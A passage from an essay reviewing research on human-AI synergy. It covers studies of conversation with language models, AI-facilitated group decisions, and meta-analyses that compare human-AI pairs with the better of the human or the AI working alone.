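*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that conversation adds something. It analyses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People working alone got 55.5 per cent right. GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 39 per cent.

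After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and people's abilities, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that using GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and using Llama raised it by 16. People also improved on questions the model couldn't solve alone, which they can't have done just by copying its answers.

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with explanations but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people working alone. The gains came almost entirely from accepting the AI's correct answers.

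This pattern is what we would expect if conversation helps people find and repair mistakes. But nobody assigned people at random to conversation or one-way advice, and the two datasets involved different people, questions and AI systems. The people with a chatbot may also have spent longer on each question, which could help even if the chatbot's replies were poor.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people got better results with the model if they were better at working out what information it had, though these people were no better at solving problems alone. The two researchers suggest that the person adapts to the model while the model does not yet adapt to the person. If so, these conversations lacked some of the symmetry that Shively, Coppin and Lachter ask for.

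Experiments on groups show that sharing more information doesn't always improve the decision. In a "hidden profile" task, each group member holds different facts, and the best choice becomes clear only when the members combine their facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent when a language model guided the discussion. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it must have helped by improving how people talked to one another.

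*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information, but this didn't significantly affect their final choice. Human facilitators made no significant difference either. Alsobay suggests that the groups still hadn't shared enough. That is plausible, because a group missing one decisive fact can agree on the wrong city, just as the convoy's operator and system agree on plan A.

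### The better of the two

A person working with a system can perform better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, as happened with CORA. Joint performance counts as synergy only if it exceeds that of whichever does better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this standard to 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

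| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to show a clear gain, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. By this definition, choosing from a ranked list of airports is a decision task, while writing a rival plan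 is closer to creation. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so letting operators edit plans won't necessarily make the pair outperform the better of the two working alone.

The most important factor was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would make it harder for operators to improve on a system that already outperforms them.

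The standard doesn't suit every decision. If the law requires a captain to make the final choice, the captain alone may be a more useful comparison. An operator who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare disasters. The standard is also a little too strict when the person and the AI are about equally good, because luck tends to inflate the higher of the two scores.

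Pooling answers can improve accuracy even without a conversation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that pooled answers from doctors and AI models beat either group alone. Before crediting a conversation with a gain, researchers should check whether combining the two sides' first answers would do as well.

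### Updates and the missing exchange

With newer AI, human-AI pairs still do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35).

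The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most of the papers didn't test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments but remains significant. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents may also have affected the results.

Many generative systems can hold a conversation, so a chat box evidently doesn't guarantee synergy. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results, both against the person alone (p = 0.005) and against the better of the two (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

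Another explanation is that people in these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten gave such feedback in any condition.

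| Conditions | Effect sizes | Pair against the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |

The positive figure is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. But the difference makes sense, because a person who never sees the outcome can't learn which explanations go with wrong answers. The agreement protocols also assume that both sides learn the outcome of each case, which most of these experiments did not allow.

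Neither meta-analysis reports how many experiments let people question the AI, correct its information and get a revised proposal. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the first meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That arrangement could include an exchange, but it also describes ordinary one-way advice. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was small and not significant (*g* = 0.22).

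The average loss of 0.23 therefore mainly describes people who receive advice and then decide. It can't show whether two-way communication works. The data are public, so researchers could go back through the 106 experiments and record what each person could tell the AI, as Berger and colleagues did for feedback.
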